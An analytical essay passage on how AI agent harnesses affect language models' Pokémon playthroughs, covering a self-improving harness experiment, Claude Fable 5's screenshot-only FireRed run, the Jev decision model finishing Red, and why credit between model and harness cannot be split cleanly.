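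| Tools | Buttons, pathfinder, boulder helper | Buttons, code, helpers and tools written by Gemini | Buttons, minimap built by the model |
| Memory | Summaries and ranked goals | Notepad and map markers | Goal tracker and notepad |
| Feedback | Guidance Gemini, every 25 turns | "Varied" | "Varied" |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | None |

Only the last row is the same throughout. Zhang and Verron used the models as released, without training them on the models' own play.

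A map appears in different rows depending on who drew it. On Blue, Zhang's program drew the map and included it in the state it gave Gemini. Verron's entry lists the minimap under tools because GPT-5 built it. If that is accurate, GPT-5 had to do some of the mapping that Zhang's program did for Gemini, which makes GPT-5's low step count on Red more impressive.

The scheme works least well in its feedback row. Karten and colleagues write that the streams only observed and acted, with no explicit way to evaluate their own decisions, and that their project introduced self-reflection. But in the Gemini stream, Guidance Gemini was criticising the playing instance before the challenge opened in July 2025, and Hershey's stream had Critic Claude. Both critics were there to give feedback, though they may not have worked very well.

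Two harnesses could match in all five rows and still produce very different runs, because the scheme leaves out the wording of the prompt (such as the instruction to play Blue as a newcomer), changes that a developer makes during a run, and how many buttons the model may press in one step. The scheme is useful as a list of what to check before comparing two streams, but it can't show how much each difference matters.

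### A model that improves its own harness

In the Continual Harness experiments, a model did the job that Zhang had done by hand on Blue. It started with a minimal harness containing the picture, a text map, the buttons and a general prompt. At regular intervals the same model took on the role of a "Refiner", which reviewed the recent play and made four passes over the harness:

1. It rewrote the prompt in response to the failures.
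2. It created helpers for tasks that kept coming up, and edited or deleted old ones.
3. It saved sequences that had worked as routines, and repaired code that had crashed.
4. It added missing facts to the memory and updated old ones.

After each revision, the game continued from the same point with the new harness, so revisions could address problems that appear only hours into a run. If the game restarted after each revision, all the time could go into improving the opening.

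Karten and colleagues compared the self-improving harness with the minimal one and with an expert harness that people had built by hand. The measure was the number of button presses needed to reach each milestone, on Red up to the third badge and on Emerald up to the second. The share of the gap that the self-improving harness closes is:

(minimal − self-improving) ÷ (minimal − expert)

In an invented example, if a game took 6,000 button presses with the minimal harness, 3,000 with the expert one and 4,000 with the self-improving one, the self-improving harness would have closed two thirds of the 3,000-press gap. Karten and colleagues report that it closed "a majority of the gap" on both games, but they don't give an exact share or break it down by model.

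They do compare stronger and weaker models on a longer stretch of Emerald, though only against the minimal harness. The table gives the costs alongside the completion rates mentioned earlier. Pro's self-improving harness started from nothing, while the Flash figure is for runs that inherited a harness from an earlier run and kept revising it.

| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
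|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

Pro had almost no room to reach more milestones, so its 40% lower cost is a better sign of improvement. Flash cost 40% more and gained three percentage points, but its results varied so much between runs that the gain may be luck. The harness made Flash-Lite worse. A model has to be fairly good already to diagnose its own failures, write a working tool and remember to use it. A weak model that tries this ends up with more instructions to read, some of them bad.

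Most of the saving in button presses came from navigation routines. At the start of a run, even the best routes they produced were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route. Repairs soon cut the excess to below 10%. The remaining gap to the expert harness was mainly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles, where the Refiner did not reliably produce good helpers.

The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether an inherited harness helped on Red. According to the main text, runs that inherited a harness and kept revising it were more efficient at every milestone than runs that started from scratch. In the appendix, these runs fall behind, eventually even behind the minimal harness, after the agent began replacing its inherited helpers with new ones it had not yet debugged. Only about 6% of its helper calls went to inherited ones, compared with 100% on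 Emerald. If the appendix is right, the extra revision on Red hurt performance even though the agent started with a harness that had already succeeded.

The minimal harness still included a text map, which came from the game's memory, marked walls, ledges and people, and extended slightly past the edge of the screen. With it, Pro reached nearly all of 31 milestones, while raw models in the PokéAgent Challenge made hardly any progress towards 15. The models and conditions differed, so the map can't explain the whole gap, but it may well have been the most valuable part of the minimal harness.

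Karten and colleagues also trained the model itself. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made no progress on Red without training. They first trained it on recordings of Gemini playing, then let it play in rounds of 256 steps in a harness that kept revising itself. After each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better answers for the parts Gemma had played badly, and Gemma trained on those. Gemma then advanced through the game from round to round. Because the harness affects what the model learns in this setup, their effects are even harder to separate.

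### Claude Fable 5 on FireRed

Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, is the clearest case of a model that needed little help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced its FireRed run from screenshots alone, and added that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools.

This is good evidence that Fable 5 is a better model, although no two of the runs shared a harness. Comparisons between harnesses are usually ambiguous because the model that does better also gets more help, but Fable 5 did better with less help. If tools help the older Claude models, or at least don't hurt them, an older model would have done no better in the minimal harness than it did with its tools. Fable 5's lead in the minimal harness would then be at least as large as the observed lead.

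Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so qingze built a harness for *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* based on the company's public descriptions. qingze later used the same harness of screenshots, notes and buttons for the fan-made Team Rocket game. It has about 800 lines of code, and every 20 turns it replaced the earlier messages with a summary written by the model. In an earlier test, a small model had written "All movement directions fail" in its notes and treated this as true for more than 1,800 turns, so qingze instructed Fable 5 in the prompt to treat its notes as guesses.

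Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. It pressed an average of 3.3 buttons per turn. Claude Opus 4.8 had never pressed more than three at a time in earlier runs of the same harness, so the number of button presses in a turn can differ between models even when their tools are identical.

One badge out of eight doesn't confirm the whole claim, but qingze considers the rest a matter of budget. The estimate of that budget is shaky. The run's 2,000 turns cost $73.50 and advanced the game's clock by about 19 minutes, while a person needs about 25 hours to finish. At that rate, a full game would take roughly 158,000 turns and cost $5,800. But *The Brave Wanderer* equates the same 2,000 turns with 2.5 to 3 hours of human play. By that measure, a full game would take no more than 20,000 turns and cost at most about $735. The first estimate is at least nearly eight times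 the second.

The 19 minutes on the clock also conflict with qingze's statement that the game never paused while the model was thinking. The session lasted 6 hours 45 minutes, so the clock should have advanced by about that much. The game was probably standing still for most of the session, which would make the test slightly easier than the description suggests, though no easier than the 2025 streams.

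Fable 5 did far worse on a different game, Pokémon Crystal, in the same harness. It played for 763 turns, restarting the game three times, and still hadn't got past Route 29, the first road, when the money ran out. It correctly worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, and it recorded the gaps it had tried.

qingze puts the difference down to memory, since Fable 5 knew the story of FireRed almost line by line and that of Crystal only in outline. That is plausible, but a missing map could explain it just as well. An explored-area map with the ledges marked would have shown which squares Fable 5 had not yet tried, and the Gemini and GPT models crossed Route 29 with help of that kind in 2025. Fable 5 could evidently do without a map in a game it knew well. One short session can't settle how much it would need one elsewhere.

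### Jev on Red

At the other extreme, a model called Jev finished Pokémon Red in September 2026 without seeing the game. Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that it took under a week. Jev receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks the one it rates most likely to be best, and returns a measure of its confidence. It is not a language model, and it can't write a note, draw a map or propose an option that isn't on the list.

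Andrew Boyd, the founder of Standard Agents, ran the playthrough. Where Gemini would have received a screenshot and a text map, Jev might have had to choose between "heal at the Pokémon Center; two of six have fainted" and "challenge the gym leader". (These options are invented.) Software then has to carry out the choice, which can take dozens of button presses.

Claude Opus 5, a much larger language model, maintained the list. Whenever Jev got stuck, Opus 5 read the record of the game and changed the options or the facts. TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un’IA con l’aiuto di Claude Opus 5* reports 474 entries in the log of software changes, nearly all of them describing an error and its fix. Jev tried 53 times to go through a closed entrance at Lorelei's room, and used the same staircase in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 cut the text that Jev received by about two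 thirds and replaced numbers with words. Useful suggestions from viewers also went into the options.

This developer intervention was larger than any on record for the first Gemini run, and a language model did most of the work. Opus 5 decided what Jev could choose from, though it never chose a move itself. Much of the understanding of the game in this run therefore came from a model other than the one named as the player, and crediting that work to "the harness", as if it were ordinary code, would be misleading.

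A separate project shows how little Jev could do without prepared options. Christian Mathiesen of the software company Frigade first had Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left Pallet Town, according to TecnoAndroid. He then had a program read the game's memory and list the permitted actions. Mathiesen writes on the project's page, *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, that Jev depended entirely on a guide for where to go next. He had a reason to stress this, since the remark leads into an advertisement for Frigade's own guide software, but it fits with the rest of the evidence about Jev.

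| | Fable 5 on FireRed | Jev on Red |
|---|---|---|
| What the model received | Screenshots | Options with facts attached |
| What it had to produce | Button presses | A choice from the list |
| Where the plan came from | The model | Mostly the options |
| Known changes during the run | None published | 474 log entries |
| A weaker result for the same model | Stuck on Route 29 of Crystal in qingze's harness | Stuck in Pallet Town when choosing buttons |

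We therefore learn very little about a model from the fact that it finished the game unless we know what it had to decide. Boyd could test how much Jev's choices mattered by having a program pick at random from the same lists. If that program also reached the Hall of Fame, the lists would explain nearly all of Jev's success. If it failed, Jev's judgement would have contributed something that the harness could not.

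### Dividing the credit

Credit for finishing a game may not divide into percentages, such as 70% harness and 30% model. The following illustration shows why. All its scores are invented, and 100 means finishing the game.

| | No harness | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random choices | 0 | 3 |
| Model | 2 | 100 |

The model finishes the game when it has the harness. Without it, the model scores 2, because its vision is poor and it has no memory of what it has done. The harness scores 3 on its own, because there is no model to use its map and notebook.

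The split of credit between the model and the harness depends on which we add first, as it did with the steps saved between o3 and GPT-5. If we add the model first, the score rises from 0 to 2, and adding the harness then raises it to 100, so the harness accounts for 98% of the gain. If we add the harness first, it accounts for 3 points and the model for the other 97.

The trouble comes from the points that neither part can earn alone:

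100 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 95

Those 95 points exist only when the model and the harness work together, and each calculation credits all of them to whichever part was added second. If the model alone had scored 40 and the harness alone 60, no points would have depended on combining them, and the split would have been 40 to 60 in either order.

Averaging the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, gives the model (2 + 97) ÷ 2 = 49.5 points and the harness (98 + 3) ÷ 2 = 50.5. This average is no use for deciding which part did the work, because it comes out near half each whenever both parts score near zero alone. Fable 5 scores zero without a program to press the buttons, and so does a program with no model to choose them, so each would get half. Jev and its lists might well come out near half each too, in which case the average wouldn't distinguish the two runs.

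The self-improving harness lowered Flash-Lite's score on Emerald, so splitting the credit between model and harness would give the harness a negative share.

The size of a contribution also depends on what replaces the removed part. Suppose an older model scores 70 in the same imaginary harness. Switching from it to the newer model then adds 30 points, although replacing the newer model with random choices would lower the score by 97. Someone choosing between the two models needs the 30-point difference, because the 97-point drop shows only that the harness can't play by itself.
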